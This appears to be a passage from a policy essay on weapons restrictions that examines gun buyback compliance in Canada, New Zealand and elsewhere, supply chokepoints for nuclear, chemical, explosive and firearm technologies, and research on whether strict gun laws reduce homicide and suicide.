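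New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in April 2019, weeks after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. A buyback of the banned guns ran from June to December. Police paid 95 per cent of a list price for a new or nearly new gun, 70 per cent for a used one and 25 per cent for one in poor condition, according to the Canadian Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Cost Estimate of the Firearm Buy-Back Program* (2021). Police judged 58 per cent of the guns to be nearly new and 2 per cent to be in poor condition. Voluntary American buybacks, by contrast, tend to attract broken and unwanted guns.

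Owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns by February 2020. Most of the banned guns had never been registered, and New Zealand's Auditor-General could not work out what share had been handed in or modified. In a statement on Scoop, *Gun buyback scheme not worth the money spent*, Brett Hudson, police spokesman for the opposition National Party, cited a police estimate of 50,000 to 240,000 banned guns and argued that the 57,716 surrendered clearly showed the programme had failed. That count means the bottom of the police range was too low, but the share surrendered could still have been anywhere from 24 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

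Swearer's figure for New Zealand, about a third, relies on a gun owners' association's estimate that there were 170,000 banned guns. *Trudeau government 'buy back' firearms plan may cost up to $6.7 billion*, from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, gives between a quarter and a third. Both could be right only if the true number of banned guns was in the upper part of the police range.

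After two mass shootings in two days in May 2023, Serbia gave people until the end of June to hand in illegal weapons, with no payment and no questions asked. People handed in more than 100,000 items, including grenades and other explosives. A 2017 estimate of 39 guns per 100 people implies that Serbians owned about 2.7 million guns. If half of those were unregistered, the amnesty collected fewer than one in ten of the unregistered guns.

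An Irish amnesty in 2006 achieved far less. According to the Small Arms Survey, police expected about 3,000 guns, based on a similar amnesty in England and Wales, but received 562. The country had at least 150,000 unregistered guns, so this was fewer than 4 in every 1,000. Irish police seized about 800 illegal guns in an ordinary year.

### Canada's ban in detail

In May 2020, less than two weeks after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, the Canadian government banned about 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms, such as the AR-15 rifle. Further bans in December 2024 and March 2025 raised the number to over 2,500, according to Juno News, a Canadian news site.

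The Government of Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) explain how the government first estimated that Canadians owned 150,000 of the guns banned in 2020. Police had records of 110,292 of them, because the law had classed these models as "restricted" and required owners to register them. The other 39,708 were ordinary long guns, which Canada stopped registering in 2012. Officials estimated the second figure by taking open-source records from that year and adding 25 per cent for market growth.

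The gun industry's trade association surveyed importers and estimated that there were 518,000 guns. The Parliamentary Budget Officer could not reconcile this number with the government's. Almost all of the difference is in guns that owners did not have to register. The industry counted about ten times as many of these as the government did. The industry's estimate is probably too high, since some imported guns will have broken or left the country. The government's is likely to be too low if the market grew by more than 25 per cent. After the later bans, the official estimate rose to about 180,000. The Western Standard reported that an official told senators this figure also relied on what the government knew in 2012.

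Individual owners in Canada could not claim compensation until January 2026, nearly six years after the first ban. A six-week pilot the previous autumn, in an area with few licence holders, collected 25 guns. The Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program Pilot* lists short notice and unclear instructions among the pilot's problems. According to CP24, a Toronto news channel, owners in the national programme had from 19 January to 31 March to declare their guns, and prices ranged from $150 to $10,000 or more.

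Canadian owners declared 22,251 guns in the first week (Bronskill, 2026, *Feds say more than 22,000 firearms reported in first week*) and more than 51,000 by 23 March (Bronskill, 2026, *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close*). They declared nearly 10,000 in the last four days. The Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026) reports more than 67,000 guns from 37,869 owners at the deadline, or about 1.8 each. Late paperwork brought the count to 68,793 by 9 June. In answer to a question in parliament, the government put the number of banned guns that individuals had owned at 166,555, for a compliance rate of 41 per cent, the Western Standard reported.

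Owners keep their guns after declaring them, and they could withdraw a declaration. Rebel News, a right-wing outlet that opposes the programme, reports in *ATIP* that owners withdrew declarations for thousands of guns. However, the official totals show no large net loss. Gunn Reid reports in *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected* that on 18 November the government still counted more than 60,000 declared guns outside Alberta and Saskatchewan. Owners in those two provinces had declared 8,589, so the total was still at least 68,500.

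The gun-control group PolySeSouvient (2026) pointed out that the guns declared in both provinces remain uncollected because the provinces refused to take part in the programme. The programme ended elsewhere in October, but in its November answer the government declined to say how many guns had been collected. It said it would report the results when the programme concluded.

Payments give a rough estimate of how many guns individuals handed in. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* reports that the government had recorded about $59 million in compensation to individuals by the end of September. Businesses had received about $1,300 for each gun they claimed, while the programme's budget assumed about $1,800. At those prices, $59 million would pay for between 32,000 and 46,000 guns, or roughly half to two-thirds of the number declared. Some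 owners may have handed in guns but not yet been paid.

Owners who declared nothing have not yet broken the law. The government has extended the amnesty four times, most recently until 90 days after the Supreme Court of Canada rules on a challenge to the 2020 ban. The government expects that ruling in 2027 (Government of Canada, *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes*, 2026). Owners who still have a banned gun after the amnesty ends could face prosecution, and they can no longer apply for compensation.

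### How the Canadian rate depends on the estimate

The 41 per cent rate is only as reliable as the estimate of 166,555 guns. The table shows what the rate would be if the same 68,793 declared guns came from other possible totals.

| Guns that individuals owned | Basis for the number | Share declared |
|---|---|---|
| 105,927 | Official total of 180,000, minus the guns that businesses claimed | 65% |
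| 125,000 | Low end of an earlier official range | 55% |
| 136,000 | Number the government budgeted for | 51% |
| 166,555 | Latest official estimate | 41% |
| 175,000 | High end of the earlier range | 39% |
| 443,927 | Industry total of 518,000, minus the guns that businesses claimed | 15% |

PolySeSouvient and its allies complain that owners reported only half of the expected guns (Bronskill, 2026, *Gun control advocacy groups say Carney Liberals haven't fulfilled firearm commitments*). The expected total they use, 136,000, is the number of guns the government set aside money for, not an estimate of how many exist. Using it makes compliance look somewhat better than the latest official estimate does.

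Claims from businesses are a good reason to distrust the official estimate. If Canadians owned 180,000 banned guns and individuals had 166,555 of them, gun shops and other businesses had about 13,400. By June 2026 businesses had claimed compensation for 74,073, more than five times as many. In the programme's first phase, 187 businesses claimed 12,143. Some claims may fail when officials inspect the guns, and the later bans probably caught shops with many newly prohibited guns in stock. Even so, an estimate this inaccurate for businesses could be badly wrong for individuals too.

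Either estimate could be wrong. If the country had 180,000 banned guns, individuals owned fewer than the government thought and declared 65 per cent of them. If individuals owned 166,555, the country had about 240,000. In June the government announced a combined total for individuals and businesses of over 142,000 guns "declared, collected, or destroyed". Measured against 180,000, that looks like 79 per cent compliance, but more than half of those guns came from businesses, which could no longer sell them and so had a strong reason to accept compensation.

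A compliance rate also counts every gun equally, however dangerous it is. According to Gunn Reid's *Roughly 38,000 gun owners sign up for Liberal confiscation program*, the GSG-16, a rifle that fires small .22-calibre rounds, was the model Canadian owners had declared most often by May, with 4,146 declarations.

### Laws that only require registration

Registration is much less demanding than a ban because owners keep their guns, yet reported compliance rates are often lower. In 1972, West German owners put only 16 to 19 per cent of the country's estimated 17 to 20 million guns on a new register. The true rate was probably higher. The estimated total was a guess, and it exceeds the 2017 estimate for the whole of Germany, which followed 45 more years of legal purchases. If the true total was 10 million, owners registered about a third of the guns.

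American states that restrict semi-automatic rifles have often let existing owners keep them if they register them. New York did so in 2013. According to Swearer, owners had registered fewer than 45,000 of an estimated 1 million rifles by 2015, or under 5 per cent. The state has no count of its own to check the estimate against. A million would be about one such rifle for every 20 New Yorkers, which seems high for a single class of gun. But even if the true number was a quarter of that, owners had registered fewer than one in five.

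Connecticut passed a similar law in the same year. Owners there registered about 50,000 rifles, but estimates of the total ran as high as 350,000, which would put the rate as low as 14 per cent. In Illinois, about 29,000 people had filed declarations when the deadline passed at the start of 2024. Critics divided that number by the state's 2.4 million licensed gun owners and got a rate of just over 1 per cent. That rate is misleading because it includes licensed owners who had no gun covered by the law, such as those with only a hunting rifle.

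These estimates are too weak to rank the states, but registration rates would remain low even if the true totals were much smaller. This may be partly because owners see registration as the first step towards confiscation. Owners also receive no money for registering, and those who don't register are hard to find because there is no register yet.

### Why compliance is higher in some places

The national programmes differ in too many ways to show what made people comply. Canada's provinces are a better comparison, because the bans, the price list and the deadline were the same in all of them. The Parliamentary Budget Officer reported how the banned guns on the police register in 2021 were spread across the provinces. The Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) lists how many guns were declared in each.

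| | Banned guns on the register, 2021 | Guns declared by 31 March 2026 | Declared per 100 on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | 8,600 | 9,801 | 113 |
| British Columbia | 19,400 | 15,600 | 80 |
| Ontario | 44,300 | 27,487 | 62 |
| Alberta | 21,600 | 7,334 | 34 |
| Saskatchewan | 4,300 | 1,255 | 29 |

The last column is not a compliance rate and can exceed 100, because owners also declared guns that were never on that register or that the government banned after 2021. It is still useful for comparing provinces. Quebecers declared more than three times as many guns per registered gun as Albertans did.

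Quebec kept its own long-gun register after the federal one closed, so its owners had more reason to think that the police would notice if they didn't hand in a gun. But the Quebec government also agreed to coordinate collection, while Alberta and Saskatchewan passed laws that obstructed it. CP24 reported that more than 4,000 people in those two provinces applied for compensation that they will not receive. Owners there were less likely to be paid or visited by the police, and their provincial governments shared their objections. The comparison can't separate these influences from the effect of Quebec's register.

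Alberta's figures suggest that a register is not enough. Police had about 21,600 banned guns in Alberta on file, but Albertans declared only 7,334, a total that may include guns that were never on the register. Unless businesses held most of the rest, the police know the names of many Albertans who have not declared their guns. Britain's register was probably so effective because the police were willing to use it and owners expected them to.

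Whether owners hand in a banned rifle depends on both the price offered and how likely they think enforcement is. Suppose a rifle is worth V to its owner, the government offers P, and the owner thinks there is a probability q of eventually losing the rifle without payment. Leaving aside any punishment, keeping it is worth about (1 − q) × V. An owner who values a rifle at $3,000 and could get $1,500 for it will keep it if q is below one half. To get more rifles handed in, the government can raise P or convince owners that q is close to 1. A threat of prison would also make keeping the rifle less attractive, but only if owners believe it.

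Owners in Canada had several reasons to think q was low. The government had already extended the amnesty three times, and on 19 March, 12 days before the declaration deadline, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the challenge to the ban. The Canadian Association of Chiefs of Police had warned in January that the programme could become a "significant operational burden". But a retailer told CP24 that many owners were over 65 and struggled with the online forms, so bad administration, rather than a decision to resist, may explain some of the shortfall.

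Speed probably helps because it leaves less time for legal challenges and organised opposition. In New South Wales the main buyback was over within 17 months of the Port Arthur massacre, and New Zealand finished its buyback within nine months of its ban. Nobody knows how many of the banned guns New Zealanders owned, though, so the country's buyback isn't evidence that speed leads to high compliance.

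Compensation matters less when owners don't want their weapons. Serbians handed in more than 100,000 items without payment. Many of these were probably left over from the Yugoslav wars, and an amnesty so soon after two massacres gave their owners an easy way to get rid of them. By contrast, the guns that most worried the Irish police belonged to drug gangs, who had a use for them.

### Do gun numbers recover?

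The number of privately owned guns in Australia has risen by about two-thirds since the buyback, to just over 4.1 million in 2026. If 1 per cent of guns wear out each year and imports ran at the rates the University of Sydney reported, the total would have returned to the level before the buyback, about 3 million, between 2003 and 2011. The Small Arms Survey's estimate for 2017, 3.6 million including unregistered guns, is consistent with that timing.

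The size of the increase in the total depends on the starting figure. *Gun laws of Australia*, an encyclopedia article, cites the Australia Institute for a rise of about 25 per cent in registered guns since 1996. The 2026 count is 37 per cent above a starting total of 3 million, and 29 per cent above the 3.2 million that The New American gives. Neither starting figure can be exact, because many long guns in three states were unregistered before the reforms.

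The buyback that began in New South Wales in November 2026 has so far made little difference to the total number of guns. Australia imports more guns in an average fortnight than owners surrendered in the buyback's first month. Owners handed in 1,949 guns that month and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026).

Ordinary licence holders in Australia can't buy the semi-automatic rifles and shotguns banned in 1996, so the growth in gun numbers has come mostly from guns that stayed legal, such as bolt-action rifles, which the shooter must reload by hand after each shot. The ban may have kept the prohibited types scarce even though the total number of guns recovered. The same could easily happen in Canada, where about 19,500 models of rifle and shotgun suitable for hunting remained legal after the 2020 ban. An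 owner who receives $1,500 for a banned rifle can spend it on one of them.

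## Why do some weapons stay rare in private hands while others spread despite the law?

Weapons tend to stay rare when making them requires something scarce that governments can guard, and when laws restrict them before many people own them. No private group has ever built a nuclear bomb, but Americans can pay as little as $10 for an illegal part that turns an ordinary pistol into a machine gun. Both crimes carry prison sentences, so harsh penalties explain little of the difference.

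A chokepoint is a scarce input, or a small set of suppliers, that a technology depends on. Advanced computer chips may be one for AI. A chokepoint makes a technology easier to control because officials can watch a few factories or shipments instead of millions of people. But it can disappear when tools get cheaper or people find a way around it.

### Nuclear material and nerve agents

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only states have produced either in quantity, so a private group would have to steal or buy the material. Smugglers have occasionally obtained small amounts. In one of the largest known seizures, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in 1994, about a tenth of what the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for one bomb.

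These materials are also easier to control because hardly anyone outside governments has a lawful use for them. Hospitals use other radioactive materials, which can't fuel a nuclear bomb but can still kill, and these are much harder to track. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic, and four people died.

The ingredients for nerve agents are easier to get than enriched uranium. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans nerve agents and allows inspections of factories that handle the main ingredients. Some of these ingredients have few peaceful uses, so an unusual order may attract attention. But the main barrier for a private group is probably the skill it takes to make a large amount without poisoning its own members.

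Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, ran into that barrier in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 members, including trained scientists, and by some estimates about $1 billion in assets. It bought chemicals through companies it controlled, and Japan had no specific law against making the nerve agent sarin until April 1995. The group built a factory to produce sarin by the tonne, but the factory never worked as planned. Sarin from smaller batches killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, with a police raid approaching, members released hastily made, impure sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people, including one who died of her injuries in 2020, and made thousands ill.

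Aum's leaders had hoped to kill on a far larger scale and take over Japan. Their attempts at biological weapons caused no known deaths. They bought a sheep station in Australia partly to look for uranium, but the search failed. They also planned to make 1,000 rifles but finished only one.

Aum is weak evidence that legal restrictions themselves work, because the group's main obstacle was the difficulty of the work. The case suggests that money and determination are a poor substitute for practical skill. But it is a single case, and Aum's leaders spread their efforts over many weapons at once, so a better-run group might have got further.

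### Explosives and their ingredients

Only a few factories make military explosives, and they sell mostly to armed forces. The largest leaks have come from governments. Libya shipped tonnes of plastic explosive to the Irish Republican Army in the 1980s, and more than 300 tonnes of high explosive went missing from an Iraqi depot in 2003. Most terrorists have no such supplier. The bombers who attacked London in 2005, Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 made their explosives from chemicals with ordinary uses.

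These chemicals, known as explosives precursors, have no natural point of control, since farmers, cleaners and hairdressers all use some of them. The European Union (EU) tried to create one where they are sold. From September 2014, a regulation barred the general public from buying certain precursors above set strengths, unless their country chose to license or register buyers. A stricter regulation replaced it in February 2021. Countries could no longer register buyers instead of licensing them, and sellers were required to check why a business customer needs a restricted chemical and to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The new regulation also covers online marketplaces.

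The European Commission reviewed the first regulation in 2017 and concluded that the public could buy fewer precursors than before and that companies were reporting more suspicious purchases, but that the threat remained high and countries applied the rules unevenly. This is some evidence that the rules reduced access, but much weaker evidence that they prevented attacks, because bombings are rare and companies may report more purchases simply because the law now requires it.

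Sales to businesses are the obvious gap in the restrictions. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011, set up a farm business so he could buy fertiliser. Checks on business customers might catch someone like him, but a seller who sees a real farm and a plausible order has little reason to refuse.

### American machine guns

The United States has far more guns than any other country but few legal machine guns in private hands. In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax, close to $5,000 in today's money, on making or transferring machine guns, silencers and some other weapons, and required owners to register them. Congress wanted to discourage or eliminate trade in these weapons because gangsters often used them, according to *National Firearms Act*, a short history by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives.

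Sales fell sharply, the political scientist Robert Spitzer says in NPR's *The Decades-Old Gun Ban That's Still On The Books* (2013). In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't punish people for failing to register a weapon if registering would expose them to prosecution. ATF says the ruling left the law virtually unenforceable until Congress rewrote it later that year.

In May 1986 Congress banned civilians from acquiring any machine gun made from then on. Existing owners could keep or sell theirs. Spitzer calls this a fairly small step, because few machine guns were in circulation, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) let it pass to win a larger bill that loosened other gun laws.

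The freeze ended the legal supply of new machine guns to private owners, so the number they legally hold can only fall. ATF's *Data & Statistics* gives about 234,718 machine guns that private people could legally buy from one another in June 2025, or roughly one for every 1,700 guns in the country. That figure is probably too high, since some of these guns belong to government agencies or no longer work. The full register lists about 2.4 million machine guns, but most have left the country or belong to police forces, dealers who supply them, and others outside the private market.

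Legal machine guns are still very rare, and weak demand isn't the reason. AmmoLand (2026), a gun-rights news site, reports that some models now cost more than a new luxury car. Many more people would presumably own one at an ordinary price.

Silencers, which reduce the noise of a shot, fall under the same 1934 law, but Congress never froze their number. Americans owned about 285,000 in 2010 and now own 6.4 million, according to ATF figures cited by The Smoking Gun, a website critical of the gun industry. The $200 tax stayed the same for nine decades while inflation removed nearly all of its value. Congress abolished it for silencers from January 2026, but annual production had already risen by over 8,000 per cent between 2000 and 2023, according to the US Justice Department.

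Silencers and machine guns appeal to different buyers, and hunters have a good reason to want silencers, which protect their hearing. Still, the comparison suggests that the freeze mattered more than Spitzer thought. Without it, machine guns might have become much more common as the tax lost its value.

### Conversion devices

The 1986 freeze controls factory-made machine guns, but criminals can now make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously by adding a small conversion device, often called a switch. American law treats the device itself as a machine gun, and possessing one is punishable by up to ten years in prison. But it is easy to hide and mail, and it works with pistols that millions of people own legally.

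ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* counts the devices that police recovered and sent to the agency for tracing. It also counts all privately made firearms, often called ghost guns, which usually have no serial number. That total includes the devices, so subtracting them gives a rough count of other homemade weapons.

| | All privately made firearms traced | Conversion devices | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
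| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

Police were also getting better at recognising these items, so the true increase was probably smaller than the table shows. In the last two rows, the total hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, but conversion devices doubled while everything else fell by 11 per cent.

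A federal rule that took effect in August 2022 may have caused some of that fall. Many ghost guns came from kits that companies sold without a background check, and the rule treated some of those kits as firearms. Officials could restrict the supply through these companies because they could find them and the companies had a business to lose. Nobody selling conversion devices to criminals is in that position. But one year's figures can't establish that the rule worked, and police may instead have sent fewer guns for tracing.

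Recent seizures suggest that conversion devices are still plentiful. In January 2026, EIN Presswire's *Federal Authorities Seize Two Website Domains Used to Import Illegal Machine Gun* reported that investigators in Boston had seized 3,093 of them in a case about imports from China. In November, police in Hennepin County, Minnesota, said they had seized almost 1,000, which they valued at nearly $400,000, or about $400 each, according to CBS News' *Nearly 1,000 machine gun "switch" kits seized in Hennepin County, sheriff says*. The state attorney general's office has said the devices can cost as little as $10.

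A Florida case suggests that the police valuation is too high. Tom's Hardware's *Man arrested for selling $50 3D-printed machine gun conversion kits* describes a 19-year-old who allegedly sold undercover agents four printed devices for $200, or $50 each. The next day he allegedly offered them 50 more, printed overnight, for $300, or $6 each.

The trend may not be the same everywhere. WRTV's *Police find fewer machine-gun conversion devices in criminals’ hands* reports that a police task force around Indianapolis seized 14 devices in the first half of 2026, fewer than the year before, and that its officers credited their own enforcement. But the task force gave no figure for the previous year. The devices were also not rare, since the task force seized only 143 guns over the same period, or about ten guns for every device.

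Several states now want to use pistol makers as the chokepoint instead. Since July 2026, California has barred dealers from selling new pistols that are easy to convert, mainly those made by Glock, an Austrian company, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California bans Glock-style handguns from commercial sale* (2026). Maryland will ban most sales and transfers of such pistols from January 2027, PJ Media's *Maryland’s Glock Ban Aims at the Gun, Not the Criminal* (2026) reports. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on newly made pistols. Glock is fighting it in court and complains that state officials would not tell it which models the law covers, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*.

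Police1's *What Connecticut's pistol conversion law could mean for LEOSA carriers* reports that redesigned Glock pistols, with features to make conversion harder, went on sale in January 2026. Minnesota's attorney general, who is suing Glock, claims that people can still convert the new models quickly. Glock denies this, according to Fox 9's *1,000 'Glock switch' machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*. WGMD's *Delaware Sues Glock Over Firearm Conversions* (2026) reports that Delaware filed a similar lawsuit in October.

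Even a perfect redesign would change only new pistols. American factories made about 49 million pistols between 2013 and 2023, based on figures in ATF's *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2024). Not all are easy to convert, but those that are will last for decades, and all three state laws let owners keep them. By contrast, Congress restricted machine guns in 1934, when few civilians owned one.

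### Smuggling and theft

People who can't buy a gun legally at home can often get one from somewhere with looser rules. The National Academies committee found this pattern among American cities in 1999. In Boston, New York and Jersey City, which all had strict laws, in-state dealers had sold fewer than half of the guns that police could trace. In Houston, Miami and several other cities with looser laws, the share was at least 80 per cent. The out-of-state handguns had typically reached the strict cities soon after their first sale, which suggests that traffickers brought them, since guns brought by people moving house would have arrived more gradually.

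Mexico has a similar problem on a larger scale. It has strict gun laws and only two legal gun shops, both run by the army. Yet *Foreword by ATF Director Dettelbach* reports that ATF traced 36 per cent of the crime guns recovered there in 2022 and 2023 to a buyer in the United States. More than three-quarters of those guns came from US states near the border. The true American share could be higher, because ATF can't trace every gun to a buyer, or lower if Mexican police mostly submit guns that look American.

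Gun trafficking can also depend heavily on a few sellers. The National Academies committee describes federal trafficking investigations from 1996 to 1998 that involved about 84,000 guns. Corrupt licensed dealers were involved in only 9 per cent of the cases but accounted for about half of the guns. Closing down a few dealers could therefore cut supply a lot, at least until traffickers found other sellers. The figures may overstate the dealers' share, however, because dealers have to keep records and may have been easier to catch.

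Theft is harder to control at its source because it can happen wherever people lawfully keep guns. Americans reported nearly 1.1 million guns stolen between 2019 and 2023, or roughly 220,000 a year, and private citizens accounted for 95 per cent of the reports, according to the Justice Department. The yearly figure is about the same as the total number of machine guns that Americans can legally trade. An older estimate, based on surveys of crime victims, was about 500,000 stolen guns a year.

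Stolen guns are a tiny share of all guns in America but could be a large share of the guns criminals acquire. In one survey the committee cites, 32 per cent of imprisoned felons had stolen their most recent handgun. In another, only 9 per cent of prisoners had stolen the handgun they used in their crime. These figures leave out prisoners who bought a gun that someone else had stolen.

### Homemade and 3D-printed guns

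Guns are old technology, and people have long made them in small workshops. The Small Arms Survey believed in 2007 that tens of millions of these craft-made guns existed, but left them out of its world total. Most are crude. In 2019, a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade guns. He killed two people nearby, but his guns jammed repeatedly and he never got inside.

3D printers make it easier to produce gun parts without a workshop or much skill. The number of printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million now, and some cost only a few hundred dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026). It is unclear how many crime guns are made with them, because the federal report that counted ghost guns did not separate printed ones from those built with kits.

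New York passed the first law aimed at 3D printers themselves in May 2026. Companies will have to sell printers that detect and block gun designs from 2029 at the earliest, or later if a state working group decides that the technology isn't ready. The law also makes it a crime to unlawfully possess or share gun blueprints, and requires police to report every printed gun they recover, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026). Those reports could give an idea of how common printed guns are.

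California followed in September with a law that may never take full effect. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that the main requirement depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a standard for the blocking technology. If ASTM hasn't published one by July 2029, the state no longer has to check for it. If it publishes just before that date, the sales restriction could easily start as late as 2032. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* adds that people who already own a printer can keep using it unchanged.

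The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' efforts, but its chairman told the Los Angeles Times that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. Critics also worry that printers will block harmless objects that look like gun parts, such as pipes and wall hooks. Both problems seem serious. A filter strict enough to stop a determined user would probably annoy many innocent ones, but a looser filter might still stop a teenager who downloads a file on impulse.

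The EU may soon have common rules on gun blueprints. Its member governments agreed their position on a new firearms law on 4 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Combating firearms trafficking* (2026). The law would require every member country to make it a crime to create, hold or share these blueprints, with a maximum sentence of at least two years, The Brussels Times reported in *EU eyes tougher fight against firearms trafficking, targeting 3D-printed weapons*.

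The governments are less strict about illegal guns themselves. They want the maximum sentence for trafficking or manufacturing to be at least three years. In February, the Commission had proposed at least eight, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets firearms trafficking with tough penalties, rules on 3D printing*. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Common rules would make it harder to run a blueprint website from the most lenient member state, but they can't delete copies that people already have or control websites outside the EU.

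### The killing of Shinzo Abe

In July 2022 a man shot and killed Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister of Japan, at a campaign event in Nara. He had built the gun from everyday materials, and police found more homemade guns in his flat. Japan has almost no guns in private hands, so the case is about as strict a test of gun control as one could find.

Abe's killing shows that no law can stop every determined person from getting a gun, but it doesn't show that Japanese law was useless. The killer spent months making a crude weapon. His first shot missed, and Abe's bodyguards failed to protect him in the two or three seconds before the second. An official review found serious failures in the security plan. With a factory-made pistol, the killer might have succeeded even without those failures.

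Japan has not seen a wave of homemade guns since then. In April 2023 another man threw a homemade bomb at Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, who was unhurt. Two attacks on leading politicians within a year are worrying, but they are compatible with a law that keeps nearly everyone else unarmed. Arming a group is much harder than building one bad gun, and even Aum Shinrikyo, with all its money, failed to make rifles in bulk there.

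### When does a restriction hold?

Restrictions seem to hold best when governments act early, the weapon has a chokepoint, demand is weak, substitutes are poor and neighbouring places have similar rules. Each of these conditions has exceptions.

Acting early helps mainly by keeping the number of weapons in private hands small. Britain banned handguns after many people had bought them, but recovered most because the police knew who the owners were. A good register can therefore partly make up for acting late. The benefit of acting early can also be lost if lawmakers let the restriction weaken, as happened with silencers.

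A supply chokepoint is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a weapon rare. Japan has very few guns, even though making one requires no closely guarded material. Military explosives pass through only a few factories and depots, but that did little to keep them from the Irish Republican Army when Libya's government chose to arm it.

Demand for legal machine guns in the United States has pushed their prices above those of luxury cars, but the freeze on new ones has held for 40 years. High prices may help it hold, because they give owners of registered guns a good reason to obey the law, and these owners would lose money if Congress allowed new ones.

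A good legal substitute makes a ban easier to enforce. An American who wants a powerful gun can legally buy a semi-automatic one, so few ordinary owners have much reason to break the law for a machine gun. But a ban does less to reduce harm if the substitute is nearly as dangerous or is easy to convert into the banned weapon. Terrorists who couldn't get military explosives have killed dozens of people with homemade ones.

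Loose gun laws in a neighboring country don't always lead to high ownership. The Netherlands has far fewer guns per person than Germany, despite the open border between them, apparently because most Dutch people didn't want a gun enough to bring one across. Drug gangs in Mexico and Ireland did want guns enough to smuggle them. Smuggling may therefore supply the people a government most wants to disarm, even if it adds little to the total number of guns in the country.

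## When fewer people may own a weapon, is it misused less?

Weapons are often misused less when fewer people may own them, but the evidence is much better for some kinds of misuse than for others. Tighter gun laws tend to go with fewer gun suicides and fewer killings of women at home. For homicide overall, the results conflict, partly because researchers study different countries and measure gun ownership badly.

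A fall in gun deaths doesn't prove that a law saved anyone, because people who can't get a gun may kill themselves or others by other means. Researchers call this switching. The better studies therefore count all homicides and suicides as well as those involving a gun.

### Sixteen European countries

Munich political scientists Steffen Hurka and Christoph Knill built their index, which rates British gun law as especially strict, to test whether strict laws save lives. Their paper, *Does Regulation Matter?* (2018), compares 16 Western European countries between 1980 and 2010. According to LMU, the index covers whether the law bans guns, allows them or allows them with conditions, what qualifications a buyer needs, what else applicants must do, and whether owners must lock their guns away. Scores run from 1 to 3.

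Hurka and Knill then looked at whether death rates were lower where the law was stricter, allowing for unemployment and the share of people living in cities. For homicide, the model has roughly this form:

homicides per 100,000 people = a + b × strictness + c × unemployment + d × urban population

In *Firearms and violence in Europe*, a review of European research, Krüsselmann, Aarten and colleagues (2021) reported that each extra point of strictness in gun laws went with about 0.2 fewer homicides per 100,000 people a year (b ≈ −0.2), or about 20 fewer in a country of 10 million. That is a large difference for Europe, where about 0.4 people per 100,000 died in gun homicides in 2019. Suicide rates were also significantly lower under stricter laws.

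Hurka and Knill found that countries with strict gun laws also had fewer killings without guns. They concluded that people were unlikely to have switched to other weapons, since switching should have made those killings more common. But a gun law has no obvious way to prevent a stabbing, so the strict countries were probably less violent for other reasons too. Those reasons may explain some of the difference in gun killings, in which case the laws had a smaller effect than the difference suggests.

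The study also contains less evidence than it seems to. Sixteen countries over 31 years give up to 496 observations, but gun laws rarely change and a country's homicide rate is usually close to the previous year's. Using a single score for strictness is another weakness. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, point out that such scores treat different laws as interchangeable, so a storage rule might count for as much as a background check. Even so, Krüsselmann and colleagues found only six European studies that met their criteria, and they rated this one good and the other five fair.

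Two of the other studies followed Austria, which introduced background checks, mental health checks and storage rules in 1997. Both found that gun homicides then fell by just under 10 per cent. The review describes this as the fall over the whole period, but guns' share of all homicides dropped from 9 per cent in 1998 to 2.6 per cent in 2008, which fits a fall of nearly 10 per cent a year much better. After 2008, gun homicides and new gun licences both rose again. The researchers blamed the economic crisis. Gun homicides and licences fell and rose together, which is decent evidence that access to guns affects gun homicides, though there were few deaths.

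### Why comparisons across the world disagree

Altheimer and Boswell (2012), in *Reassessing the Association between Gun Availability and Homicide at the Cross-National Level*, found that the relationship between guns and homicide depends on the region. They studied 43 countries between 2000 and 2005. The Journalist's Resource's *Reassessing the association between gun availability and homicide rates* summarises the results:

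| | Where guns were more available, gun homicides were | Where guns were more available, all homicides were |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Higher | Higher |
| Rich Western countries | Higher | Lower |
| Eastern Europe | Slightly lower | Lower |

Altheimer and Boswell suggested that people in Eastern Europe, and perhaps in the West, keep guns mainly to deter attackers. That is possible, but several Western countries with many guns, such as Switzerland and Norway, are also rich, peaceful places where people hunt. Each region also had an average of about 14 countries, so one or two unusual ones could easily change the result.

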